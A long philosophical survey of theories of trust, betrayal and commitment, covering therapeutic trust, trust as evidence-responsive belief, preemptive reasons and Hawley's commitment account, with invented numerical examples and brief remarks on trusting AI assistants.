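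Karen Frost-Arnold proposed in 2014 that to trust someone to do something is to accept, for the purposes of planning, that they will do it, whether or not one believes it. Carter objects that parents can trust a teenager with the car and still buy extra insurance, which means planning for the possibility that he will not bring it back safely. Keren holds that trusting someone involves declining to take precautions against their failure. Carter replies that this may be true of taking a person's word, but that in other cases it depends on the precaution. Insurance limits the damage if the teenager fails, whereas sending people along to supervise him makes failure less likely, and only supervision seems to replace trust. The distinction is persuasive, and it explains why parents who have insured the car can still complain of betrayal when their son races it.

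Jones suggested in 2004 that a therapeutic truster thinks the other person *ought* to come through, without being optimistic that they will. Carter's counterexample is a chief executive who hopes to start a romance with a junior employee and, to build trust, gives the employee a task far beyond their abilities. The executive knows that success would be more than anyone could reasonably expect. This case is less convincing than the insurance example, because if the executive doesn't think the employee ought to succeed, a failure would give no grounds for feeling betrayed, and the executive seems to be betting on the employee rather than trusting them. Jones's suggestion also explains why a half-expected failure can be a betrayal, since someone can doubt that the son will drive carefully and still think that he should.

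In Carter's own account, trust is a performance with an aim, like an archer's shot. Ordinary trust succeeds if the trusted person takes care of things as entrusted. It may also strengthen the relationship as a side effect, which Carter calls default therapeutic trust. In *overriding* therapeutic trust, the wish to build trust makes the risk seem worth taking, and the aim is to build it *through* the other person's success. The parents miss this aim if their son damages the car, if he drives carefully but their relationship is no stronger, or if it grows stronger for some unrelated reason.

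On this view, therapeutic trust takes skill. Asking a teenager to look after a small cactus for the weekend is too easy a task to build trust, while the executive sets one that is too hard. The person being trusted must also be able to respond. Carter imagines Diane, a troubled teenager who babysits well but, after a recent trauma, is closed to trusting anyone. In a variant, she is open to trust in general but holds a grudge against the person who hired her. The job makes her more trustworthy but creates no trust between them. Carter counts this as a failure, though it seems to achieve Horsburgh's original aim of making someone more trustworthy.

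Carter's account is a good guide to when therapeutic trust is well placed, but not to when its failure is a betrayal. In both versions of the case, the trust fails to achieve its aim. Diane still betrayed nobody, because she looked after the children as asked and did not owe her employer a closer relationship.

### What the trusted party must be like

Trust can make someone more trustworthy only if they notice it and can tell it from supervision. They must also care about something it involves, such as the truster's good opinion, the truster's need or their own idea of who they could be. They must be capable of the task and free enough to let what they care about affect how they do it. If the aim is a lasting relationship, they must also be open to one with this particular truster, and the change in them must last.

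An AI assistant might meet some of these conditions within a conversation. The user who discloses an illness could add, "I'm trusting you with this." Since the assistant's replies depend on the text of the conversation, the sentence could change what it does. A tester could find out by running the same task many times with and without the sentence. If the assistant were more discreet with it, a user could reasonably forecast more discretion. That would not show that the assistant cares about the user's trust, because the sentence might work simply as an instruction to keep the matter private. In that case, "This is confidential" should work equally well. The forecast would be reasonable either way, but the explanations that Pettit, Faulkner and McGeer give apply only if the trust matters to the party being trusted.

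A conversation does not normally alter the underlying model, so one user's trust can affect later conversations only if the system stores a record of it or the developer uses it in further training. Training could make a model more discreet, but it would do so by rewarding discreet replies, whether or not anyone had trusted the model to give them. Pettit's mechanism fits the developer more easily than the model, because a company can see that its customers rely on it and has a reputation to lose.

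## Trust as a belief that answers to evidence, 2008 to 2023

Hieronymi bases her account of trust as a belief on the difference between reasons that concern how the trusted person will act and reasons that don't. Parents who lend their son the car may want to save themselves a drive, hope to build his character, and think he will probably be careful, but only the last reason concerns how he will drive.

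### Reasons for trusting and reasons for acting

Hieronymi concludes that reasons that show trust to be useful, valuable or even required are not reasons for which anyone trusts a particular person to do a particular thing. She argues that people fully trust someone to do something only if they believe the person will do it, and that they can believe something only for reasons they take to bear on its truth. The value of trusting a son to drive carefully does not bear on whether he will, so it cannot be a reason for which his parents trust him.

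Hieronymi defends the claim about belief, since people do seem to believe things because it suits them. She argues that to believe something is to settle a question. Suppose the parents become convinced that believing in their son would be good for the family. They have then settled whether the belief would be good, but not whether he will drive carefully. They may wish they had the belief, or plan to acquire it, but they don't yet have it.

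For Hieronymi, the parents' wish to encourage their son is a reason to hand over the keys, but this doesn't show that they trust him partly in order to encourage him. Wanting to avoid another trip to the soccer field is also a reason to hand over the keys, and nobody would call that a reason for trusting him. She treats the two as the same kind of reason, even though the wish to encourage him refers to trust. The more the parents need such reasons to make up for a lack of confidence, the less they trust him.

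The argument is most convincing for trust in what people say. Someone in Holton's trust circle who doubts that the group will catch her still has to decide whether to fall, and she can do it for the group's sake, whereas someone who doubts a friend's story has no such decision to make. She can act as if the story were true, but a friend who asks her to believe it wants more than that. Holton thought she could decide to trust her friend and so come to believe the story. Hieronymi objects that she would then know her belief came from something unconnected with its truth, and that a rational person who noticed this would lose the belief.

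Hieronymi distinguishes the "purist's" notion of trust, measured by confidence, from a looser, liberal notion, measured by how much people risk. This distinction removes much of the conflict between claims 1 and 2 of the puzzle. In the liberal sense, the climber whose only hope is her bitterest enemy trusts that enemy a great deal, so claim 2 is false. In the purist's sense, she hardly trusts her enemy at all, so claim 1 loses its most striking example.

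It still matters which sense of trust is tied to betrayal. Besides the two cases of the betrayed secret, Hieronymi supports the purist's sense by observing that people try to protect themselves by deciding in advance that someone will probably let them down. They seem to assume that doubt would lessen the betrayal. The strategy usually fails, because wanting to avoid being hurt is no reason to think another person unreliable.

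People do behave like this, but they also do it when nobody could betray them. Students waiting for exam results tell themselves they have failed, because low expectations make most bad news easier to bear. This suggests that doubt softens the feeling of betrayal, but it doesn't show whether doubt makes the betrayal itself less serious.

### Believing a person and reading a thermometer

A belief account also has to explain what makes a belief a trusting one. Suppose a friend denies having made a serious mistake at work. A listener who has worked out how often she tells the truth could treat her denial as good evidence, but he would be treating her like a good thermometer, an image Hieronymi takes from the philosopher Richard Moran. If she turned out to be lying, he would merely be disappointed that his prediction was wrong. Believing that she is trustworthy helps but is not enough, because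 a trickster can believe that of his victim and treat her honesty as just another useful fact.

Hieronymi tentatively suggests a solution based on how people know their own plans. A woman who intends to go to a lecture at noon believes that she will be there. She bases this belief more directly on her reasons for going, such as an interesting topic, and on the assumption that she generally does what she has most reason to do, rather than inferring it from her intention as an observer might. On this suggestion, trusting other people means forming beliefs about what they will do in a similar way, from *their* reasons, and above all from the reason they have because someone is counting on them.

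This could explain why people rarely ask for proof before they trust. They assume that they will act on their own reasons unless something suggests otherwise, and perhaps they assume the same of others. The trickster is still a problem, because he too can reason that his victim knows he is counting on her and is the sort of person who responds to that. Supposedly, he treats her reasons as evidence while a truster relies on them "directly", but Hieronymi admits that this notion needs more work.

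### A reason not to check

Hieronymi thus allows that trusting beliefs do not rest on ordinary evidence. Keren thinks a belief account can keep the link with evidence and still explain three features of trust that philosophers had used against such accounts. Trust resists contrary evidence, as with Baker's accused friend. It can wither when people examine its grounds. And people sometimes give it therapeutically to those they doubt.

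Keren argues that when David takes Susan's word for something, he can keep believing it even though he knows he believes it because he trusts her. If his trust were only a feeling or a stance that happened to cause the belief, knowing this should undermine the belief. Keren's explanation for why it doesn't is that trusting Susan includes believing that she is honest and knows what she is talking about, which makes her word good evidence.

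Yet a speaker who asks for trust offers something besides evidence. Sandy asks us to take her word for a conclusion, while Evelyn gives us very good evidence for the same conclusion. If we accept it at once, Evelyn can fairly complain that we should have considered everything else we knew. Sandy cannot make that complaint without taking back her invitation to trust her.

Keren explains the difference with the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's concept of a preemptive reason, which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. When an officer orders a soldier to wait, the soldier has a reason to wait and also a reason not to decide by comparing the merits of waiting and moving. Sandy likewise offers both evidence and a reason not to form an opinion by weighing other evidence.

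According to Keren, all trust works like this, because trusting someone means not taking precautions against them. A shopkeeper who believes that her employee is honest, but switches on the security camera just in case, doesn't really trust him. If she is filming only to train future staff, she may well trust him, because the camera isn't a precaution. If she is so nervous about him that she forgets to switch it on, the fact that it is off doesn't show that she trusts him. Whether she trusts him depends on whether she sees a preemptive reason, meaning a reason not to act on precautionary reasons.

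This explains why trust resists evidence and why reflection weakens it. Weighing evidence is one way to guard against being let down, so people with a reason not to guard against this also have a reason not to weigh accusations against someone they trust, or to keep re-examining their grounds for trust. If they do keep re-examining them, that person may notice and become less willing to respond to their dependence.

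Keren considers this a better explanation than Jones's appeal to a feeling of optimism. Parents who hear their child crying may remind each other that they can trust the babysitter, and go on watching their show. They cite her trustworthiness as a reason to ignore the crying. But someone who is afraid of a small dog may forget all the times it did no harm, and once reminded, would not cite the fear as a reason to dismiss that evidence.

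The account also predicts that two people who examine the same patient cannot both knowingly take the other's word for the diagnosis, though each can check his diagnosis against the other's. If Tim believes the diagnosis because Tom does, and Tom believes it because Tim does, each will have to give it up when he learns this. Each had set his own evidence aside in favour of the other's, so neither belief has any support.

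Keren concedes that preemption does not explain therapeutic trust, and argues instead that when we doubt someone, we trust them only as far as we believe in them. Suppose a captain orders a sergeant to act as if he trusts a private. The order gives the sergeant a preemptive reason not to take precautions, but the sergeant may not trust the private at all. He would be trusting the private only if his reason came from something he believed about the private.

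In another of Keren's examples, Mrs Barnes has learned in counselling to feel optimistic about her faithful husband, but she still has grave doubts about him. If he found out, he could complain that she did not really trust him, and she could not answer him by saying that she did trust him and merely doubted his trustworthiness. The example is a strong objection to the view that optimism is enough for trust. It is a weaker objection to therapeutic trust, because part of Mr Barnes's complaint is that the doubts are unfair given his spotless record, and a teenager with a bad record could not make that complaint.

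Keren leaves some room for claim 1. A young man may have little evidence that his first love will be faithful, but if their love cannot flourish unless he believes she will be, trusting her may be reasonable all things considered. The belief is still unjustified, and so is anything he believes simply because she tells him.

### An accusation in numbers

Ordinary updating on evidence explains much of trust's resistance to contrary evidence. Suppose someone accuses a charity's treasurer of theft, and such an accusation is ten times as likely if she is guilty as if she is innocent. The accusation then divides the odds that she is honest by ten. A friend whose experience of her supports odds of 19 to 1 ends at 1.9 to 1, a probability of 1.9/2.9, or about 0.66. A close friend who starts at 99 to 1 ends at 9.9 to 1, or about 0.91. The table adds a stranger with no view either way and a second,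 independent accusation of equal strength. All the figures are invented.

| Prior odds of honesty | Before | After one accusation | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger, 1 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Friend, 19 to 1 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| Close friend, 99 to 1 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

After one accusation, the stranger is nearly sure that the treasurer is guilty and the close friend still thinks she is innocent, yet both have responded correctly to the same evidence. Friends may also know something about the accuser. If he has a grudge and might well have accused her even if she were innocent, the accusation may be only twice as likely if she is guilty as if she is not. The friend whose confidence in her innocence started at 0.95 should then lower it only to about 0.90.

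Only the friend who knows nothing against the accuser and stays at 0.95 confidence needs a preemptive reason. Ordinary updating would lower her confidence to 0.66, and the preemptive reason has to justify the difference. An observer may find it hard to tell whether a loyal friend has weighed an accusation and found it weak or has declined to weigh it. More accusations would show which, because someone who is updating loses confidence with each one.

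Keren points out that people who take a speaker's word become less sensitive to their own evidence but more sensitive to the speaker's. This often leaves them better informed, especially if the speaker is an expert, whose word preempts more than an ordinary witness's does. A patient may do well to ignore what he has read about rashes once a good dermatologist has looked at his. But news that she bought her diploma should defeat his preemptive reason to defer to her, because it undermines the belief that gave him that reason.

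Evidence about a rash is usually easy to separate from evidence about the dermatologist, but evidence that a friend stole money as treasurer is also evidence that she is dishonest. She knows better than anyone whether she took it, but she would know that even if she were guilty. Trust in her depends on her being honest, so it cannot be a good reason to set aside serious evidence of theft.

Preemption is easier to defend when the evidence is weak. Suppose a child is only 1.1 times as likely to cry with a careless babysitter as with a good one. Parents who are 95 per cent sure that theirs is good should hardly change their minds when the child cries, so they lose almost nothing by ignoring it. Making this a habit is risky, because twenty such signs, if independent, should lower their confidence to about 74 per cent, and parents who dismiss each one as it comes will never notice this.

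### What friends may believe

Some philosophers think that friends owe each other more than accurately updating their beliefs on the evidence. In her work on hope, McGeer uses an example from George Eliot's *Middlemarch*, in which plausible rumours circulate that the young doctor Lydgate has taken a bribe. Two of Dorothea's friends prefer to wait for evidence that clears him, but Dorothea refuses to suspend judgement. According to Simpson's *The Value of Trust* (2023), Dorothea would be repudiating the friendship if she failed to believe in Lydgate's innocence, but by believing in it she risks being wrong about him.

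The philosophers Keller and Stroud have argued that friendship can give people practical reasons for belief. Wallbank and Reisner object in *Trust, Testimony, and Reasons for Belief* that, even if this is right, such reasons don't affect how likely a friend is to be telling the truth. Trust without evidence therefore seems irrelevant to what one should believe if one wants the truth, and trust based on evidence seems redundant. If careful measurements show that a coffee taster can reliably judge how strongly a cup is extracted, her record is a good reason to believe her about the next cup, and trusting her seems to add nothing to that reason.

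Wallbank and Reisner nevertheless think that trust without evidence can sometimes supply a further reason for belief, neither evidential nor merely practical, because trusting can help people learn. Something like this happens in Middlemarch, where Lydgate tells Dorothea his side of the story because she believes in him. But she needed only to be willing to listen, and once he has told her, she has ordinary evidence.

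*Trust in the guise of belief* proposes, as a compromise, that trust plays the role of a belief but may respond to practical concerns. This fairly describes Dorothea's state of mind, but she would be just as mistaken if Lydgate had taken the bribe.

### Believing someone who promises

Keeping a promise is largely up to the person who makes it, whereas Lydgate can no longer change whether he took the bribe. *Promising against the Evidence* (Marušić 2013) argues that this difference affects what people may believe. Suppose a man promises his wife that he will stop smoking, although both know that many people who promise this fail. Marušić thinks the man need not be insincere or irrational, though it seems he must be one or the other. This is because, on Marušić's view, when an action is up to us, our reasons for doing it partly determine whether it is rational to believe that we will.

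In *Evidence and Agency*, Marušić develops the idea, drawing on Jean-Paul Sartre. The smoker can decide what he will do instead of predicting it, and what makes a decision rational differs from what makes a prediction rational. If stopping is important to him, he can rationally believe that he will stop even though the evidence is against it. For beliefs about what is up to us, Marušić therefore gives up claim 3, that belief should answer to evidence alone.

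A more cautious smoker might promise only to try. *Promising to Try* (2015) describes a dilemma that Marušić sees in such a promise. If trying requires the man to resist temptation, he is still promising against the evidence, and if it doesn't, he has committed himself to too little. *The Promising Puzzle* offers a different reply. It accepts that promising against the evidence is morally problematic, but argues that people's evidence often supports the belief that they will succeed where many others have failed. The smoker may know, for example, that he has never broken a promise to his wife.

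The wife can't decide whether her husband stops, as he can, because it isn't up to her. When discussing trust in *Evidence Agency and Bad Faith*, an interview with 3:16 AM, Marušić turns from Sartre to Strawson to explain what is wrong with viewing other people as objects of prediction. In *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance*, he describes trust as a belief held from the participant stance. On this view, the wife can believe her husband in light of his commitment, much as Hieronymi's truster relies on the other person's reasons.

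This explains why it would be insulting for her to answer his promise by citing a relapse rate. But most people who relapsed presumably had excellent reasons to stop too, so his reasons alone cannot show that he will succeed. If an insurer asks her whether there will be a smoker in the house next year, the relapse rate matters to her answer. She can respect her husband by giving weight to his promise and his record of keeping promises, while still considering how often other people fail.

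### Heeding evidence without hunting for it

Simpson doubts that philosophers will ever agree on what trust is, because the word applies naturally both to a small child waiting for breakfast and to ruthless competitors fixing prices. He asks instead when people should trust, and starts with the benefits of trust. Trust makes people more effective, provided the people they trust are trustworthy. It also expresses respect, which is why it is rude to ask one passer-by for directions and immediately ask the next. Simpson calls trust evidence-constrained when it responds mainly to evidence of trustworthiness, while trust that responds mainly to considerations such as respect and friendship goes beyond the evidence.

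Simpson's main thesis is that evidence normally constrains trust. He means first that practices of trust and distrust work to ensure that people trust the trustworthy, partly by inducing people to *be* trustworthy. Where such practices persist, it is rational to start by trusting someone who invites trust, unless there is a reason not to. People seldom have to revise that starting assumption in a culture with firmly established norms of trustworthiness.

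He allows exceptions, mainly when people are repairing trust after a betrayal. In Victor Hugo's *Les Misérables*, for example, the former convict Jean Valjean steals a bishop's silver. The bishop lets him keep it, gives him the candlesticks too, and reminds him of a promise he never made, to become an honest man.

In the calculation, Simpson's starting assumption is a high prior that people acquire by living among others who mostly keep their word, so it can rest on evidence even when the truster knows nothing about the particular person. Pozzi (2024), in *On the normality of trust*, objects that Simpson neglects people who, because of structural inequality, find that others do not normally keep commitments to them. Their experience supports a lower prior, so by Simpson's own standard their distrust may be as reasonable as other people's trust.

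Simpson also answers the objection that anyone who goes by the evidence isn't really trusting. As Pozzi explains, he distinguishes using the evidence one already has from searching for more, which may undermine trust. In Wallbank and Reisner's example, a woman who hires a private investigator to find out whether her business partner is stealing does not trust him. But if the bank happens to send her a statement that shows money missing, she can take it seriously without having distrusted him beforehand.

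This sets a better limit on preemption than Keren does, since he thinks trust also gives people reasons to ignore evidence that turns up unsought. The woman's trust gives her a good reason not to hire the investigator but no reason to throw the statement away.

According to Pozzi, Simpson argues that trust constrained by evidence can also be respectful, because it shows people that the truster thinks they are competent and willing to keep their commitment. This seems right, since a reference means little as a compliment if the manager recommends everybody. But Valjean had not earned a compliment, and the bishop's trust helped him because it did not depend on his record.

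### False beliefs that do not betray

Even if trust should follow the evidence, an account of trust as belief has yet to explain betrayal. Suppose a hiker believes that a mountain path is open, and a woman believes that her husband is faithful. Both have equally good evidence and are 95 per cent sure, but both are wrong. The hiker is annoyed at having to turn back, while the woman feels betrayed and has been. Something other than the quality of their evidence or their level of confidence must explain the difference.

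One could appeal to preemption and say that the wife had lowered her guard. But pilots flying through cloud learn to follow their instruments and set aside their own sense of balance, and a faulty instrument does not betray them. Keren can reply that trust also requires believing that the trusted party has goodwill and responds to one's dependence, and no pilot believes that of an altimeter. That is a real difference, but a trickster may believe the same of his victim and not check up on her.

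On Hieronymi's suggestion, the wife expected her husband to be moved by her counting on him, and the affair shows how little it did. This explains well why the affair hurts her. But people can be wrong about how much their reliance matters to someone without being betrayed. The neighbour who counted on daily lifts to work may have believed, on good evidence, that the driver would not leave him stranded. He was mistaken, but if the driver never owed him the lifts, the driver did not betray him.

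Wallbank and Reisner propose conditions for appropriately feeling betrayed that mainly concern what the other person did. That person must have made a commitment to you and knowingly failed to honour it, out of a lack of care or respect, while aware that this would harm your interests. You must also know about the commitment and the failure. The conditions do not include how confident you were. A user who confides in an AI assistant because of its good record of discretion could be in the pilot's position or the wife's, and the user's belief, evidence and lowered guard might be the same in both.

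## Commitments and what betrayal responds to, 2014 to 2026

The deceived wife's husband had promised to be faithful, but nobody had promised the hiker an open path. Katherine Hawley based her account of trust on this kind of difference in a 2014 paper and a 2019 book, *How To Be Trustworthy*. On her account, trusting people to do something means believing they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet it. Distrusting them means believing they have the commitment but not relying on them to meet it.

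### Leftovers and promises

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes an example from Hawley in which a colleague misjudges quantities and regularly brings too much lunch to work. You come to rely on eating the leftovers. If one day there are none, you go hungry, but the colleague has nothing to apologise for. Now suppose the two of you like eating together, he has described his plans for tomorrow's lunch, and you have said how much you are looking forward to it. Hawley thinks that, to the extent that he has committed himself, you could reasonably feel betrayed and expect an apology if he brought nothing.

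Hawley arrived at this view by asking what distrust is. The University of St Andrews' *Prof. Katherine Hawley on Trust, Distrust, and Commitment* gives the example of friends who do not buy us champagne five days a week. We don't rely on them to do so, but it would be odd to say that we distrust them. Not relying on someone who wishes us ill need not amount to distrust either. Tallant (2022), in *Trusting What Ought to Happen*, reports Hawley's case of an honourable opponent who campaigns to have her imprisoned for imaginary crimes. She can't rely on this opponent for help and knows that the opponent wishes her ill, but she need not distrust someone who fights her honestly and openly.

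On Hawley's account, you can predict whether the colleague will bring lunch tomorrow from his past behaviour and anything else you know about him, but whether you could fittingly feel betrayed if he didn't depends on whether he had committed himself to bringing it. Hawley can therefore drop claim 2 of the puzzle, because you can trust him without believing that he will bring lunch. She can also keep claim 4, because your doubts do not cancel his commitment.

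Claim 3 still applies to your belief that he has a commitment, so trust can go beyond your evidence about what he will do, but not beyond your evidence about what he has committed to do. Hawley also follows Holton in holding that you can rely on people while doubting them, but not while believing outright that they will fail. On her view, then, you can't trust him while you are sure that he will let you down.

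Commitment and confidence can each be present or absent, which gives four kinds of case. Three come from Kirton's *Matters of Trust as Matters of Attachment Security*. Maria has a deadline tonight, and her flatmate Izzy has told Maria she will buy her some food. John also has a deadline, but he is counting on his flatmate Elis to do the usual shopping and plans to take something from the fridge without Elis noticing. Yolanda strongly suspects that her partner Xavier is cheating on her. The fourth case comes from Hawley. A traveller in the Wild West meets an armed stranger in a desert where everyone knows there are no rules, and can't tell whether the stranger will shoot.

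| | Confident | Doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| **Commitment** | Maria expects Izzy to bring food. If Izzy doesn't, Maria is surprised, and Izzy has let her down. | Yolanda suspects that Xavier is unfaithful. If he is, she is not very surprised, but he has betrayed her. |
| **No commitment** | John expects to find food in the fridge. If there is none, he is surprised but has no complaint against Elis. | The traveller fears that the stranger will shoot. If the stranger does, it is a terrible wrong but not a betrayal. |

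When things go wrong, people's confidence affects how surprised they are, but whether anyone has betrayed them or let them down depends on commitment. Hawley treats Judas much as Xavier is treated in the table, and holds that Jesus did not trust Judas at all.

The desert case is the most open to dispute. Hawley accepts that the stranger has a moral obligation not to kill the traveller but denies that the stranger has a *commitment* not to, because nobody out there has promised, even implicitly, to respect anyone's life. A stranger who shoots is therefore vicious but not untrustworthy. Matthew Bennett, in *Demoralising Trust*, supports the distinction with a less violent pair of cases. If a stranger steals your laptop, you can resent the theft, but feeling betrayed would be out of place. You would be right to feel betrayed if the stranger had first promised to watch the laptop while you took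 a phone call, because the theft would also break that promise.

### What an unspoken commitment covers

Many commitments are not promises. Hawley allows that people can acquire them through a role or a convention, and that they may be trivial or unwelcome. For example, your best friend may never have said she would support you in difficult times. According to the University of St Andrews, you would still be right to feel betrayed if she didn't, because of the role she has come to play in your life. But a doctor committed to looking after your health has no commitment to prescribe you opioids, however much you were counting on them.

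Kirton reports that, on Hawley's view, mutual expectations can also create commitments unless we explicitly warn people not to rely on us. This seems a lot to expect of the person relied on. The driver who gave his neighbour daily lifts to work may never have said that they might stop, but it would be harsh to conclude that he had committed himself to continuing them. Bennett warns against treating trust as a coercive power that lets people impose obligations on others simply by entrusting things to them. It seems better to ask what the driver did to encourage the neighbour to rely on him. If he said "See you tomorrow" every evening, and knew the neighbour was selling his own car but said nothing, he bears considerable responsibility for that reliance.

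The neighbour's feeling of betrayal can't settle whether the driver had a commitment. We need independent evidence, such as what the two of them said, how they had behaved before and what people in their position normally expect of each other.

Even when people agree that there is a commitment, they may disagree about what it includes. Israel (2025), in *Navigating Vagueness*, imagines a parent who goes away on urgent business and leaves a three-year-old son with a close friend, Mel. The boy needs medicine every day, and the parent has written down the exact dose. Then Mel is left with only half the medicine the boy will need, and she can't reach the parent or the doctor. She can't follow the instructions for the whole trip, but she would be breaking the parent's trust if she decided that the shortage excused her from giving him any medicine.

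Israel contrasts this with a friend who goes to buy concert tickets and finds them sold out. She has not broken anyone's trust, because buying the tickets is no longer up to her. In both cases the original task has become impossible, but only Mel has to find another way. Israel explains the difference by arguing that we rely on people to follow the rules that make up our relationship with them, not just to perform particular actions. We expect a friend who looks after a child to protect the child's health, and the written dose was only a means to that.

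This gives the right answer about Mel. It is less helpful where past conduct fits more than one rule. Suppose Mel had looked after the boy many times and had always followed his parent's instructions. She might have been following the rule "Do what the parent says" or "Do what is best for the boy", and nobody could have told which until the two conflicted. Israel recommends talking and practice to reduce such disagreements, but people can't discuss every situation in advance.

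Vague commitments also make it harder to predict what someone will do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman needs a lift to hospital, and that her friend keeps 95 per cent of the commitments she recognises. If the friend has promised the lift, there is a 0.95 chance that she will provide it. If the friend has only an unspoken commitment to help in hard times, there may be a 0.6 chance that she takes this to include the lift. If she doesn't, there may be a 0.2 chance that she offers anyway. The chance of a lift is then (0.6 × 0.95) + (0.4 × 0.2) = 0.65. The friend is equally reliable in both cases, but in the second the woman knows less about what her friend thinks she has committed to. If no lift comes, the woman may not know whether her friend broke a commitment or understood it differently.

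### Keeping a promise by not doing what one said

Promises made in words also leave things unsaid. In *Disappointed Yet Unbetrayed*, Hinchman uses this fact to separate betrayal from disappointment. In Hinchman's sense, people *disappoint* our trust if they do not do what we trusted them to do, whether or not anyone feels disappointed.

People can betray trust without disappointing it. One of Hinchman's examples is someone who does what you trusted her to do, but only because another person forces her. She may not have betrayed you, although you have learned something about her. A better example is a witness who answers your question correctly by guessing. She tells you the truth, as you trusted her to, but you also trusted her to know what she was talking about.

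People can also disappoint trust without betraying it. In Hinchman's main example, a farmer promises to harvest the crops of two friends, Albert and Andrew, while they are travelling. Locusts attack the farmer's land and Albert's land next door, and he is too busy fighting them off to harvest anything. He owes Andrew an apology, though he has a good excuse. He owes Albert only an explanation, because harvesting among the locusts would have damaged Albert's crops more than leaving them in the field. The point of the promise was to meet Albert's need for a healthy crop, so the farmer was true to it even though he did not harvest as he had said he would.

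Hinchman argues that Albert can't hold the farmer to the literal words of the promise. Someone who has promised to grill at a picnic doesn't need permission to stop when a thunderstorm breaks, even if one guest insists that a promise is a promise. The point of the promise, as both sides understood it, matters more than the wording. This is convincing when the point is as plain as it is in the picnic example. If Albert came home and argued that half a harvest would have been better than none, he and the farmer would have to work out what they had agreed, much like Mel and the boy's parent.

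Hinchman holds that, strictly speaking, people can be *faithful* to our trust only if they have given us some assurance, because otherwise they have nothing to be faithful to. This makes it harder to explain the case of a best friend who never promised her support, a case that Hawley's wider notion of commitment covers.

Hinchman also holds that we can trust people without positive evidence that they are reliable, as long as we would stop trusting them if we learned that they were not. This permits trust when evidence is scarce, as Baier's account did, but not when there is strong evidence against the person.

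### Repairs that bring the forecast back

Tallant (2017), in *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust*, gives a counterexample to Hawley's definition of distrust. Hilary is choosing a Christmas present. An online retailer promises to deliver in time, and she knows from experience that it will, but she buys from a local shop, partly because she likes to support local businesses. She believes that the retailer has a commitment and does not rely on the retailer to meet it, so by Hawley's definition she distrusts the retailer, which is plainly false.

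If an employee asked Hilary whether she trusts the retailer, she would say yes. Saying that the retailer has no commitment to her until she places an order would avoid calling her distrustful, but it would also imply that she doesn't trust the retailer. Tallant therefore counts people as trusting if they believe that they *could* rely on the other to meet the commitment, and as distrusting only if doubts about the other are what stop them from relying. Kelsall, who doesn't treat reliance as part of trust, requires the truster to believe that if she relied on the other person to keep a commitment, that person would keep it.

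By 2022 Tallant had replaced the commitment with an obligation. On this account, trusting people to do something means believing that they ought to do it and that they would do it if the occasion arose. One argument for the change concerns Elizabeth, who has ordered food for a dinner on which her promotion may depend. When it is too late to make other arrangements, a friend tells her about the company's terrible record, and she becomes convinced that the food will not arrive on time. Tallant says that Elizabeth no longer trusts the company but still meets Hawley's conditions for trust, because she recognises the company's commitment and still relies on it. But if you cannot rely on someone you are convinced will fail, Elizabeth has stopped relying on the company and is only hoping. Hawley can then say that Elizabeth distrusts the company, which seems right.

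Two of Tallant's other cases are harder for Hawley to explain. In one, a runner who has only just qualified for a final announces on television that he is there to win, and a gambler who is nearly broke bets everything on him. In the other, a detective learns that a man has given in to a blackmailer and agreed to rob a shop. She plans an operation around the robbery, but the operation collapses when he changes his mind. The gambler and the detective each believe that someone has made a commitment, and they rely on it. Yet the gambler doesn't trust the runner, and the detective can't complain that the man betrayed her.

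The fact that neither commitment was made *to them* isn't enough to explain these cases, because Hawley thinks you can trust someone to keep a promise made to another person. In her example, a friend promises your daughter a lift home from a party, and you trust the friend when you rely on that promise by drinking several glasses of wine. Perhaps the difference is that the friend could expect a parent to depend on her promise, whereas the robber had no idea that the detective existed. If so, Hawley needs to say more about who can rely on a commitment, as well as what it includes.

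An obligation does not explain betrayal any better. A thief ought not to steal your laptop, but stealing it is a betrayal only if the thief had promised to look after it. Tallant's account does explain why we talk of trusting a ladder, since a sound ladder "ought" to hold our weight in the sense that we expect it to.

The repairs also undo part of what Hawley achieved by dropping claim 2. Kelsall's account and Tallant's later one both require a belief about what the other person would do. If the evidence is against that belief, reasonable trust can't go beyond the evidence after all.

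Bennett brings back confidence for a different reason. Suppose Charlie has agreed to have dinner with you on Thursday. She is forgetful and has also accepted an invitation from David, but you know it is for the same dinner. You can be sure she will be there, though her turning up will be no evidence that she is trustworthy. Bennett concludes that trusting people involves confidence that their commitment will *motivate* them.

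Bennett often uses "commitment" differently from Hawley. A *normative* commitment, such as a promise, binds people whether or not they still care about it. A *psychological* commitment is an attachment to a person, project or value that gives someone reasons to act. We may trust a colleague to put more work into a conference than her duties require because we know she cares about doing it well. People often ask for a promise precisely when they do not trust someone to care.

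Bennett's main example is a friendship that fades. Andrea and Ben have been close since childhood, and Andrea trusts that Ben will keep wanting her company. When she returns from a year abroad, his interests have changed, and although he treats her kindly and honestly, he gradually stops seeing her. Bennett argues that Ben has disappointed her trust without doing anything wrong. While they were friends, he may have owed her time and attention, but he did not owe her his continued friendship. She may be hurt as badly as if he had betrayed her, even though no one is to blame.

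This description of Andrea's loss is persuasive, and it suggests that "commitment" covers both what Ben cares about and what he has undertaken to do. What he cares about is the better guide to what he will do, so it bears on Andrea's forecast, while what he has undertaken bears on whether she can complain. If Ben had promised to meet her at the airport but didn't turn up because he had lost interest in her, his change of heart would explain his absence without excusing it.

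### The men on the raft

Kirton argues that people can feel betrayed even when they know that nobody has broken a commitment. The example comes from the psychiatrist Abram Kardiner, quoted in Judith Herman's *Trauma and Recovery*. A navy veteran's ship had sunk, and he had spent about twelve hours in the water when a destroyer arrived. It picked up the officers first, although they were relatively safe in lifeboats. The men clinging to his raft waited another six or seven hours, and some of them drowned. Realising that his own side thought him expendable disturbed him more than the enemy attack had. Kirton takes the officers-first procedure to have been a commitment that the veteran understood, so he felt betrayed by his side even though it had kept its commitment.

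Kirton adds the example of a couple who agree to a casual relationship in which neither has to be faithful. One of them may still feel betrayed on learning that the other has been seeing someone else. Kirton says it would be ad hoc to explain this by inventing an implicit promise of faithfulness, since the explicit agreement was meant to rule one out.

The couple make the better case. A rule that officers go first sets the order of a rescue, but it doesn't permit leaving the men in the water for hours after the officers are safe. Sailors might reasonably think that their navy had committed to saving them as quickly as it could. If so, the veteran's feeling may have been fitting, and Hawley can explain why.

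The couple's agreement is clearer, and Kirton accepts that the partner who saw other people did nothing blameworthy. He objects that Hawley explains when someone has committed a betrayal, but not what makes people liable to *feel* betrayed. This is a gap in Hawley's account, but her answer to claim 5 still stands, because a feeling of betrayal can be common and painful and still be unfitting.

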